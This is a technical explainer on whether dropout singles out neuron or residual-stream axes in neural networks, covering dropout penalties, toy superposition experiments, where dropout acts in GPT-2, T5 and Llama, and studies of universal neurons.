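Adding dropout is enough to single out the coordinate axes in simple models whose architecture treats all directions alike. However, features do not always line up with those axes. In one toy experiment, they did at a dropout rate of 0.4. In another, they did at rates above about 0.5, but low rates pushed them away from the axes. Early language models typically used a rate of 0.1, so these results give little support to the idea that dropout aligned those models' features with individual neurons.

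### The penalty for a linear readout

Suppose the next layer reads the activations h = (h₁, …, hₙ) through a linear map, and training minimizes the squared error between the output and a target y. Let wᵢ be the output weights of coordinate i, the vector it adds to the output per unit of activation. Without dropout, the error is

L = ‖y − Σ hᵢwᵢ‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and the sum runs over all coordinates.

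Dropout replaces hᵢ with mᵢhᵢ/(1 − p), which has the same average but varies from step to step. It equals hᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its average square is hᵢ²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of its average gives the variance:

hᵢ²/(1 − p) − hᵢ² = hᵢ² p/(1 − p)

Each coordinate has its own independent mask value, so the random errors from different coordinates are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up. The expected error with dropout is therefore

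L + p/(1 − p) × Σ hᵢ²‖wᵢ‖²

The second term, the dropout penalty, is large when the output depends heavily on a few coordinates with large activations and large weights.

Rotating the activations and counter-rotating the weights leaves the output unchanged, so the loss L stays the same. The dropout penalty generally changes, because it depends on how the activations and weights are divided among the coordinates. Dropout therefore creates a privileged basis.

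There are two exceptions, in which rotation doesn't change the penalty and dropout therefore doesn't favor one set of axes over another. The first is when the weight vectors wᵢ are at right angles to one another and all have the same squared length c. The penalty is then p/(1 − p) × c‖h‖², and rotation doesn't change it because h keeps its length and the rotated weight vectors are still at right angles and equally long. The second is when the activations have the same mean square in every direction. In that case the average penalty over many inputs is unchanged, whatever the weights are.

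### One feature on one axis or two

Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the dropout rate p is 0.1, so p/(1 − p) is 0.111. If the feature lies along the first of two axes, the activations are (1, 0) and the weights that read it are also (1, 0). The penalty is 0.111 × 1 × 1 = 0.111. If the feature is spread equally over both axes, the activations and the weights are both (0.71, 0.71). Each coordinate contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sum is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.111 × 0.5 = 0.056.

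Spreading the feature across two axes halves the penalty, but it also lowers the chance that dropout removes no part of the feature from 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table extends the calculation to more axes.

| Axes the feature is spread over | Expected squared error | Chance that no part is dropped | Chance that all of it is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
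| 4 | 0.028 | 0.66 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.0000000001 |

These figures can support either arrangement. Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones, which favours spreading the feature out. But if a later computation depends on the whole feature, even a partial loss matters, which favours a single axis. Suppose a later neuron responds only when the feature reads above 0.8. A feature on one axis fails to trigger it 10% of the time. A feature on two axes reads only 0.56 when one coordinate is dropped, so it fails 19% of the time. If the threshold were 0.3, the feature on two axes would fail only 1% of the time.

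Now suppose a second feature, absent from this input, has the direction (0.71, −0.71). When dropout removes one coordinate of the first feature, what remains partly resembles the second. This adds an expected squared error of 0.056 to the reading of the second feature. The total is again 0.111, so spreading the first feature out has only moved half of its error to the second feature's reading.

Applying a ReLU would remove the negative false readings and reduce the total to 0.083. But if the model also represents two features that point opposite to the first two, the total is 0.111 again. The better arrangement therefore depends on how the features are read and how many there are.

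### What the penalty does in linear networks

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives this penalty for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. It also works out which weights minimize the total error. In all of these solutions the hidden units are equally important, so dropout favours many units of limited influence over a few important ones. A unit's importance here is the length of its incoming weights multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights.

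The reason is easiest to see in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, when it uses the same weights to encode and decode. The penalty is then proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. If two units have squared lengths of 3 and 1, this sum is 3² + 1² = 10. Some rotation makes both squared lengths 2 without changing what the network computes, and the sum falls to 8. Whenever units have unequal lengths, a rotation can lower the penalty in the same way.

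In the smallest example, with one input, one output and two hidden units, the best weights lie along (1, 1) or the equivalent diagonals, exactly halfway between the axes. Mianjy and colleagues trained this network with penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 (dropout rates of about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5), and it reached the diagonal each time. They also proved that even the smallest dropout rate has this equalizing effect in autoencoders of this kind.

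Larger layers can be rotated in more ways without increasing the penalty. A rotation of 80 coordinates has 3,160 adjustable angles, while making 80 units equally important imposes only 79 conditions, so many rotations minimise the penalty equally well. The penalty also does not require a unit to represent one feature. For linear networks, the answer to Nanda's question is therefore that dropout creates a weak privileged basis that does not favour axis alignment.

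*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the result to linear networks with many layers. It leaves open how the penalty changes with nonlinear activation functions and common classification losses. Language models use both, with the next token as the class to predict.

### Toy experiments with nonlinear readouts

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition is a good place to test the effect of a nonlinear readout. It compresses a list of features x into a smaller hidden vector h, then tries to recover them:

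h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU acts on the output, not on h, so rotating h along with the weights doesn't change the output. Without dropout, the hidden axes are therefore arbitrary.

To investigate Nanda's question, a machine learning practitioner added dropout to h. All the features were equally important, and in the main experiment each was present with probability 0.2. The practitioner trained many models with two hidden dimensions and recorded the direction of each model's longest feature vector.

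These directions avoided the axes at low dropout rates and gathered on them above about 50%. Without dropout, they were spread evenly around the circle, so the training algorithm alone cannot explain either pattern.

The alignment also appeared in models with more hidden dimensions, again only at high dropout rates and when features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent. With dense features, it was much weaker or did not appear. The experimenter had expected dropout either to have little effect or to keep features off the axes, and could not explain why sparsity mattered.

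The evidence consists mostly of plots, and the main measure follows only one feature per model. This is enough to show that dropout can create a privileged basis, since that requires only one clear example. It is less reliable for estimating the exact rate at which the effect reverses.

Pona used the same kind of model in *Superposition and Dropout*, mainly with a dropout rate of 0.4 and with some features more important than others. With two hidden dimensions and five sparse features, the model without dropout represented all five, spaced evenly in a pentagon. The model with dropout represented at most four. These lay along the axes in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

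The pentagon shows why dropout makes tightly packed features harder to tell apart. If one feature lies along the first axis, its neighbour has the direction (0.31, 0.95). When dropout removes the neighbour's second coordinate, the remaining vector points along the first feature. Before scaling, its dot product is 0.31 with the wrong feature and only 0.10 with the right one. A feature lying on an axis disappears completely when its coordinate is dropped, but it leaves nothing that could be confused with another feature.

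Models with 20 features and five hidden dimensions also showed less superposition with dropout when features were sparse. The exception was when features were dense and varied in importance, where dropout slightly increased superposition by leading the model to represent some less important features weakly.

Dropout also made the models worse at recovering their inputs, so perhaps they had less superposition because they had learned less. To check this, Pona stopped training a model without dropout once it performed as well as the one with dropout. The model without dropout still had much more superposition, which suggests that dropout changes how a model arranges its features as well as how fast it learns.

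At a dropout rate of 0.15, performance and superposition were both between their levels with no dropout and at a rate of 0.4. The post does not report whether features still lined up with the axes at 0.15. That result would have been useful because 0.15 is much closer than 0.4 to the rates used in language models.

High dropout rates aligned features with the axes in both experiments, but the rate needed differed. Pona found alignment at 0.4, below the other experiment's threshold of about 0.5. The difference in feature importance may explain this, though neither experimenter tested it.

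As a speculative explanation, Pona suggests that a feature spread over n neurons escapes dropout with probability only (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. When p is 0.4, that probability is 0.6 for one neuron and 0.36 for two. This fits the finding that features align with the axes at high dropout rates, but not that they avoid the axes at low rates. The squared-error penalty fits the avoidance but gives no reason for features to move onto the axes as the rate rises.

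### Does dropout make neurons polysemantic?

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout should make neurons less specialized. They treat a network as a noisy communication channel in which each dropout layer erases a fraction p of the signal. A code without redundancy loses information at every layer, so an initial capacity C falls to about C(1 − p)ᴺ after N layers. A redundant code can recover erased information along the way and keep about C(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and 12 layers, a code keeps 28% of its original capacity without redundancy and 90% with it.

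A network can represent each feature redundantly by spreading it over several neurons, so that the others still carry it when dropout removes one. Each neuron then helps represent several features, which makes it polysemantic. On this account, dropout makes single neurons harder to interpret.

Marshall and Kirchner tested the argument by training an image autoencoder at various dropout rates and measuring how the variation in its activations was spread across independent directions. Higher dropout rates generally concentrated the variation in fewer directions. The researchers took this as a sign of redundancy.

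This is reasonable evidence that dropout makes a network more redundant, but it doesn't show that the neurons became polysemantic. The researchers did not count features per neuron. Their measurement depends on how much variation lies in each independent direction, and rotating the activations doesn't change that. The measurement would therefore give the same result for a layer with one feature per neuron and for a rotated version in which every neuron mixed several features.

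Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe a different way for noise to produce polysemantic neurons, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights happen to assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. This sharing is accidental and need not provide useful backup.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that dropout reduced superposition in small networks, although one might expect an increase if dropout makes networks spread their features out. They trained the networks on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. The input contained all 12 bits and a signal indicating which task to perform. The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 ReLU units, and the dropout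 rate ranged from 0 to 0.9.

They then used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features each network represented. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a larger learned set. If qᵢ is the share of total activation belonging to direction i, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares count as 4 effective features, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

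The number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%. Accuracy also fell, so the network may have failed to learn some features it needed. Bereska and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and they didn't measure whether the features were aligned with the neurons. Their experiment also couldn't show whether dropout creates a privileged basis, because the ReLU in the hidden layer already creates one.

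The loss of features was sharpest in narrow networks. This fits the theory of linear networks, in which the penalty at the best solution is inversely proportional to the width of the hidden layer. The theory also predicts that networks will lose features, because dropout shrinks every direction the network uses and can eliminate the weakest ones.

### Can both results be right?

Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout can increase polysemanticity and reduce superposition at the same time. If each feature needs several neurons as backup, it uses more of the layer's capacity, and fewer features fit. The network then represents only the most useful features.

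For example, a layer of four neurons could represent one feature as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and another as (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Both features use every neuron, so all four neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition. If dropout removes one neuron, either feature can still be read at three-quarters of its strength, before scaling. The drawback is that the four neurons represent only two features.

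The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two ideas in the same way. It defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether the features can still be read back, not by what single neurons respond to. Marshall and Kirchner's account is compatible with this, because they count superposition among the codes that dropout corrupts.

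This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it in the networks trained on the parity tasks. That would require counting how many neurons each feature uses as well as how many features there are. The explanation also doesn't account for Pona's result, in which superposition fell but the features moved onto single axes, leaving them with no backup.

Spare capacity might account for the difference. The features in Pona's models always outnumbered the hidden dimensions, so any backup would have displaced another feature, whereas a network with spare capacity has room for both. An experiment could test this by holding the dropout rate fixed, varying the number of neurons per feature, and checking whether features stop aligning with the axes once there is enough room.

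### What happens at a rate of 0.1?

The typical dropout rate in early language models was well below the rates that aligned features with the axes in toy models. The penalty weight p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, 0.67 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5, so for the same activations and weights, the penalty is nine times as strong at 0.5 as at 0.1. The results from rates closest to 0.1 are evidence against alignment. Mianjy and colleagues' smallest network settled halfway between the axes at a rate of about 0.09, and low rates pushed features off the axes in the experiment with equally important features.

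In the toy models, nothing else favours one direction over another, so even a weak penalty from dropout can determine which directions features take. For the hidden neurons of a language model, the activation function already makes the axes special, and dropout can only strengthen or weaken that effect. Dropout could matter more in the residual stream, where the architecture leaves the axes nearly arbitrary and early transformers also applied dropout.

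Real layers are also much wider than those in the toy models, which strengthens the case for spreading features out. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 typically makes the reading of a feature on one axis fluctuate by 33% of its strength, but by only about 1.2% if the feature is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Dropout will almost certainly remove some parts of the spread-out feature, but each part is so small that this hardly matters. False readings of other features can be similarly small, and a later activation function could filter many of them out.

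These calculations assume a linear readout and squared error. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) warns that simple approximations of the dropout penalty can mislead even in one-layer networks. It also finds that in some deep networks the penalty grows exponentially with depth, while the usual penalty on large weights grows only linearly. A dropout rate that has little effect in a toy model could therefore matter more in a language model with dozens of layers.

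Direct evidence from language models is scarce. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to specialized language models, takes its redundancy argument from Marshall and Kirchner. They did examine GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI probably trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Variation in its activations was spread over many directions in every layer, which by their measure indicates relatively little redundancy. In their image autoencoder, even a rate of 0.2 produced a somewhat more concentrated pattern. This suggests that a low dropout rate need not make a language model highly redundant, but the two networks differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence about dropout itself.

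In the discussion of Pona's post, one reader predicted that dropout in a transformer would reduce superposition within each layer but cause different layers to duplicate one another's computations. Pona agreed only that dropout's effect would probably be more complicated in a transformer than in a simple autoencoder. If the reader is right, looking for backups among the neurons of a single layer would miss much of the redundancy that dropout creates.

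## Where does dropout act in a transformer, and which axes could it single out?

GPT-2-style models apply dropout to the embeddings, the attention weights and the output of every attention and MLP layer, but not to the neurons inside the MLP layers. Dropout could therefore single out the axes of the residual stream. The direct reason to study single neurons in these models was not dropout but the elementwise activation function, which models trained without dropout still have.

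### GPT-2's dropout sites

Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows where dropout acts as the model turns text into predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the steps are:

1. The model adds an embedding for each token to an embedding for its position. Embedding dropout zeroes some of the 768 numbers in the sum, which starts the residual stream.
2. An attention layer normalizes the stream and computes three vectors for each of its 12 heads at each position: a query, a key and a value. Each head compares queries with keys to get its attention weights, and attention dropout zeroes some of them.
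3. Each head uses the remaining weights to add up value vectors from different positions. A linear map combines the results from all the heads into 768 numbers. Residual dropout zeroes some of these, and the layer adds the rest to the stream.
4. An MLP layer normalizes the stream again. A linear map produces 3,072 numbers, GELU turns them into neuron activations, and another linear map produces 768 numbers. Residual dropout zeroes some of these before the layer adds them to the stream.
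5. After 12 blocks, the model normalizes the stream once more and converts it into a score for each possible next token, with no further dropout.

In step 4, the neuron activations go straight from GELU into the next linear map. The GPT-2 settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* include dropout rates for the embeddings, attention weights and layer outputs, but none for the neurons.

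This code is from Hugging Face, not OpenAI, but its three dropout rates match the three kinds of dropout in OpenAI's GPT-1 paper, so the placement is probably right.

### Models that drop neurons

In Hugging Face's code for T5, by contrast, dropout acts between the ReLU and the second linear map, so it zeroes individual neurons. The original T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, which zeroed each neuron at about a tenth of token positions. T5 also has attention and residual dropout.

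It is less certain whether the original 2017 transformer dropped neurons. The text of its paper, reproduced with comments in *The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018), does not mention it. The reference implementation is part of a Google software library described in *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018). Google Research later adapted it for experiments with sparse networks, and the adapted code has a separate dropout rate for neurons, called "relu_dropout", which is 0 in version 1 of its settings and 0.1 in version 2.

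Version 1 is closer to the paper. Version 1 and the paper both increase the learning rate over the first 4,000 steps, while version 2 does so over 8,000. Version 2 also normalizes the stream before each layer, whereas the paper's model does so after. The 2017 base model therefore probably did not drop its neurons. Version 1 also sets attention dropout to zero, which suggests that the base model had no attention dropout. This evidence is not conclusive, because Vaswani and colleagues used an earlier codebase as well as Tensor2Tensor.

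### Residual and hidden-activation dropout

A small example shows the difference between dropping neurons and dropping a layer's output. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons with activations 2 and 1, and their output weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer's output is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). At a dropout rate of 0.5, which doubles whatever dropout keeps, the possible outputs are:

| Type of dropout | Neither kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Both kept |
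|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-activation (acts on neurons) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (6, 2) |
| Residual (acts on output coordinates) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 2) | (6, 2) |

Hidden-activation dropout can remove everything one neuron contributes. Residual dropout removes one coordinate of both neurons' combined output but leaves each neuron's effect on the other coordinate intact.

Residual dropout depends only on the sum y = W_out a, so two layers that produce the same y from different neurons receive the same noise. In GPT-2's MLP layers, only the GELU activation function rules out rotating the neurons. Without it, rotating the neurons and counter-rotating W_out would leave y unchanged, and residual dropout would not favor the original neurons over the rotated ones.

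Even in T5, dropout does not create new special axes among the neurons. It preserves both symmetries that ReLU allows, reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, because every neuron has the same chance of being dropped and a rescaled zero is still zero. Dropout on hidden activations can still change how a network arranges features among its neurons, through the penalty described in the previous section.

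### The residual stream

Without dropout, GPT-2's architecture does little to single out coordinates of the residual stream. The one complication is LayerNorm, its normalization step, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The linear map that follows can usually absorb the learned vectors γ and β, so they need not privilege the axes. Subtracting the mean removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The division then depends only on the length of what remains, which rotation does not change. Any rotation that leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place is therefore still a symmetry, so 767 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions are free to rotate.

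The final LayerNorm is an exception. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, so that matrix cannot absorb the LayerNorm's scale γ without also changing the embeddings. This makes the axes slightly special even without dropout.

Residual dropout breaks the symmetry much more directly. At a rate of 0.1, it zeroes about 77 of the 768 numbers that a layer would otherwise add to the stream at each position. Among rotations and reflections, only those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs leave the pattern of noise unchanged. LayerNorm also rules out flipping only some of the signs, because that would change the mean. Embedding dropout singles out the same axes at the start of the stream.

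Residual dropout gives the residual stream a privileged basis, although in the toy models, dropout rates near 0.1 tended to push features away from the axes.

### Inside an attention head

Attention dropout acts on pairs of token positions. If Aₛₜ is the weight that position s gives to position t, and vₜ is the value vector at t, a head's result at position s during training is

zₛ = Σₜ mₛₜ Aₛₜ vₜ / (1 − p)

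The mask value mₛₜ multiplies the whole of vₜ, so dropout on the attention weights never removes a single coordinate of a value vector. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions, and dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes the smaller weight, the larger is rescaled to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The head then outputs 0.78 times the first value vector, and this is true in any choice of axes.

Each attention head in GPT-2 Small has value vectors with 64 coordinates. We can apply any invertible linear map to these vectors and undo it in the head's output matrix without changing the model's behavior, with or without attention dropout. Residual dropout doesn't change this because it acts after the model has combined the heads. The coordinates of queries and keys are similarly arbitrary in GPT-2, since a head uses only their dot products. The division into heads is not arbitrary, because each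 head has its own attention weights.

Attention dropout matters more for the claim about redundancy. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, dropping that weight removes nearly all of the head's output. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this happens a tenth of the time, so training in effect often ablates heads that attend to a single token.

### Could residual dropout affect neurons indirectly?

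Residual dropout could still shape neurons through their output weights. When a later component applies a linear map to a layer's output, the dropout penalty from the previous section applies to the coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a signal over more of them reduces the error. At low dropout rates, training might therefore favor neurons that write to many stream coordinates. But this effect concerns how a neuron's output weights relate to the stream's axes, and does not favor neurons that respond to one feature over those that respond to several.

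The same penalty favors backups in separate layers. Suppose a layer writes a signal to one stream coordinate, with a dropout rate of 0.1. Splitting the work between two neurons in that layer makes no difference, because dropout acts on their sum. If two layers share the work instead, the expected squared error halves and the chance of losing the whole signal falls from 10% to 1%, because each layer has its own mask.

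GPT-2's residual dropout therefore favors duplicating work across layers, as the reader of Pona's post predicted, but not across neurons in one layer. Training may not produce this duplication, however.

The best direct evidence of an indirect effect comes from Stolfo and colleagues, who compared the unembedding matrices of two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in residual dropout. This matrix converts the final stream into next-token scores, and its singular values measure how strongly it responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions in the stream. These values were generally lower in the model trained with dropout, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest, so that model had a clearer set of directions with almost no direct effect on its scores.

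Some neurons in the last layer, known as entropy neurons, write mainly to such directions. Their output makes the stream vector longer without favoring particular tokens. The final normalization then scales the vector down, which shrinks the differences between the token scores and makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but this is an inference, because they compared the two models' unembedding matrices and not their neurons.

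They also expected dropout to align information with a particular basis in the stream. Their measurement gives some evidence of redundancy, but it cannot test for alignment because rotating the stream leaves the singular values unchanged.

### A Llama-style block without dropout

Meta's Llama models have the same overall structure as GPT-2, but their normalization step, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean. So without dropout, any rotation of the residual stream is a symmetry, provided that the linear maps absorb the learned scales. Inside the attention heads, the axes of the value vectors are as arbitrary as in GPT-2. But Llama encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, which singles out the pairs but no particular axis within a pair.

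Llama's MLP layers use a gated activation, SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the stream:

a = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down a

SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth function much like GELU. For each neuron, the gate reading controls how far the neuron is switched on, and the up reading controls the size and sign of its activation. PaddleNLP's code for T5 applies dropout to the product a in an MLP layer of this form. Llama's MLP layer has the same product without the dropout.

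Multiplying a neuron's row of W_up by any nonzero number c, including a negative one, and dividing its column of W_down by c leaves the layer's output unchanged. Suppose a neuron's gate reading is 2, its up reading is −3 and its output weights are (1, 0). SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the activation is −5.28 and the neuron adds (−5.28, 0) to the residual stream. Flipping the signs of its up weights and output weights changes the activation to 5.28 and the output weights to (−1, 0), so the neuron still adds (−5.28, 0).

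The gate weights can't be flipped in sign or rescaled in the same way. Flipping their sign changes SiLU(2) = 1.76 to SiLU(−2) = −0.24, and no rescaling of the other weights can correct for this on every input. Doubling the gate weights can't be corrected for either, because SiLU(2) is not twice SiLU(1), which is 0.73.

A rotation also cannot mix two neurons, except in special cases. When a neuron's gate reading z is large in magnitude, SiLU(z) is close to z if z is positive and close to 0 if z is negative. Each neuron therefore switches on as the input crosses the boundary where its gate reading is zero. A mixture of two neurons generally has two such boundaries, so a single SwiGLU neuron, which has only one, cannot reproduce it. Two neurons with identical gate weights share a boundary and can be mixed. Otherwise, the symmetries are reordering the neurons and rescaling them, including by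 a negative number.

So Llama's neurons, like GPT-2's, have a privileged basis even without dropout, but researchers have to pay more attention to the sign of their activations. A GPT-2 neuron's large activations are all positive, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. A SwiGLU neuron can have large activations of both signs, and these push the residual stream in opposite directions. A researcher who looks only at the texts with the highest activations could miss what the neuron does when its activation is large and negative.

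The sign also matters when comparing models. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across models by finding the highest correlation between their activations. This is reasonable for GELU, but two equivalent SwiGLU neurons could have a correlation of −1, so comparisons of Llama-style models should ignore the sign of the correlation. Rescaling similarly affects the size of activations, but multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output weights gives a measure that does not depend on the choice of scale.

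The table summarizes which axes the architecture and dropout single out at each location. Training can also single out axes, as Adam appears to do in the residual stream.

| Location | What privileges its axes with dropout | What is left without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, GPT-2 | Embedding and residual dropout | A slight effect of the final LayerNorm, and probably Adam |
| Residual stream, Llama | Residual dropout, if developers added it | Probably Adam; nothing in the architecture |
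| Attention weights | No feature axes here; dropout acts on pairs of positions | No feature axes here |
| Value vectors inside a head | Nothing | Nothing |
| Queries and keys | Nothing in GPT-2 | Nothing in GPT-2; position encoding singles out pairs of coordinates in Llama |
| MLP neurons, GPT-2 | GELU; dropout does not act here | GELU |
| MLP neurons, original T5 | ReLU; dropout acts here but adds no new axes | ReLU |
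| MLP neurons, Llama | SwiGLU; dropout here would add no new axes | SwiGLU, with each neuron's sign and scale arbitrary |

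## Are individual neurons still meaningful units in models trained without dropout?

Some individual neurons are still meaningful in models trained without dropout. Researchers have found neurons in these models that respond to one kind of text, neurons that recur in separate training runs, and neurons that change a model's answer when adjusted. Only about 1% to 4% of neurons recur in the models tested, and that share does not rise or fall with the dropout rate. There is little evidence that single coordinates of the residual stream stand for anything, though a few take extreme values, largely because of the Adam training algorithm.

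### Sparse probes in Pythia

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one, which tests whether features line up with individual neurons. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a feature with a random direction would typically have only about 1.8% of its length along any one neuron, so a single-neuron probe would detect it poorly.

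They ran these probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, looking for over 100 features in ten categories. Broad features of the context, such as whether the text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Early layers represented many features, such as the compound "social security", through combinations of polysemantic neurons. The weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used far more superposition than the rest. In larger models, features depended on fewer neurons on average, although some features split into finer ones and others did not change.

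Probes can mislead because their results depend on the examples chosen. If a researcher looks for a "politician" neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass the test. Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot conclusively show that a neuron has only one meaning, since nobody can check it against every possible feature.

The Pythia models were trained without dropout, so neurons that closely track a single feature can form without it. Because the study included no models trained with dropout, it could not show whether dropout would have produced more such neurons.

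### Neurons that recur across training runs

In their later study of the Stanford GPT-2 replicas, Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in four others of the same size. For each neuron, they kept the highest correlation in each of the other models.

A high correlation is not enough to show that the neuron axes matter. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, and mixtures of neurons might match just as well as single ones. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in the other models by a random matrix, which approximates a rotation. They subtracted the second result from the first to get the excess correlation:

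excess(i) = average over models of [highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a rotated coordinate]

Suppose a neuron's best matches average 0.8 on the original axes and 0.2 on the rotated ones. Its excess correlation is the difference, 0.6. If the rotated matches averaged 0.45, the excess would be 0.35, because much of the similarity would not depend on the choice of axes.

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis.

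| Model | Dropout rate | MLP neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium replica | 0.1 | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| GPT-2 Small replica | 0.1 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The paper also reports 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which is 1.27% of the total. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

Dropout alone cannot explain these figures. The two GPT-2 models have the same dropout rate, but the smaller one has more than three times the share of universal neurons. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M have different dropout rates but almost the same share.

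Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models have fewer universal neurons. This could explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models, but not the low share in Pythia-160M, which is the same size as GPT-2 Small. If size does matter, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are the fairest pair for judging dropout, and here the model with dropout has far more universal neurons. Dropout may have contributed to that gap, but so may the other differences between the two models:

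- **Training text:** GPT-2 Small learned from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and Pythia from the Pile, a more varied collection. The correlations came from Pile text, so only Pythia was tested on the kind of text it had learned from.
- **Position encoding:** GPT-2 Small adds a learned vector for each position, while Pythia rotates part of its queries and keys.
- **Context length:** 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 Small and 2,048 for Pythia.
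- **Numerical precision:** 32-bit for GPT-2 Small and 16-bit for Pythia.
- **Layer order:** Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, while GPT-2's run one after the other.
- **Token matrices:** Pythia, unlike GPT-2, has separate matrices for embedding tokens and scoring the next one.

### What universal neurons respond to

Most universal neurons have a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a particular initial letter, and Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Still others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical properties such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada.

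A typical universal neuron's value before the activation function is negative on most tokens and large and positive on a few, as one would expect of a detector for a single rare feature. The other neurons' values usually follow something close to a bell curve, which a sum of many unrelated influences would produce.

In the second half of the layers of GPT-2 Medium, which was trained with dropout, a growing number of neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained without dropout, show largely the same pattern, so it does not depend on dropout.

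About 96% to 99% of neurons fell short of the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. That is a fair reading, but the test is strict, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one model without a close counterpart in four others. For example, two training runs might divide the topic "medicine" among their neurons differently.

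### Near-duplicate neurons

Many universal neurons had apparent duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The duplication surprised them, because a model could get the same effect from one neuron with larger output weights and use the others for something else, and they offer five possible explanations.

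The first is weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. It gives only a weak incentive to split a job among several neurons, because each copy needs input weights as well as output weights. A ReLU neuron whose input and output weights each have length 1 has a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. Two copies with input and output weights of length 0.71 each contribute half of the original output, and their combined penalty is 4 × 0.71², which is also about 2. Weight decay would favour splitting only if the original neuron's input and output weights had different lengths. These models use GELU, for which the calculation is only approximate.

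The second explanation is dropout, but the researchers point out its weakness. The dropout acted on the layer's output, not on individual neurons, so it favours duplicate neurons in different layers but not within the same layer. The neurons that respond to single words are mostly in the first two layers, so dropout might explain duplicates split between those layers.

Some duplicates could also have been useful early in training and persisted because later training couldn't remove them. Or the neurons could duplicate each other only on common features. Two neurons might both respond to "on" while each also responds to its own set of rare features, which would make them polysemantic.

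The last explanation is that the neurons form an ensemble. If each detects the same feature with independent error, averaging their outputs reduces the error. The average of four such neurons would have half the typical error of one.

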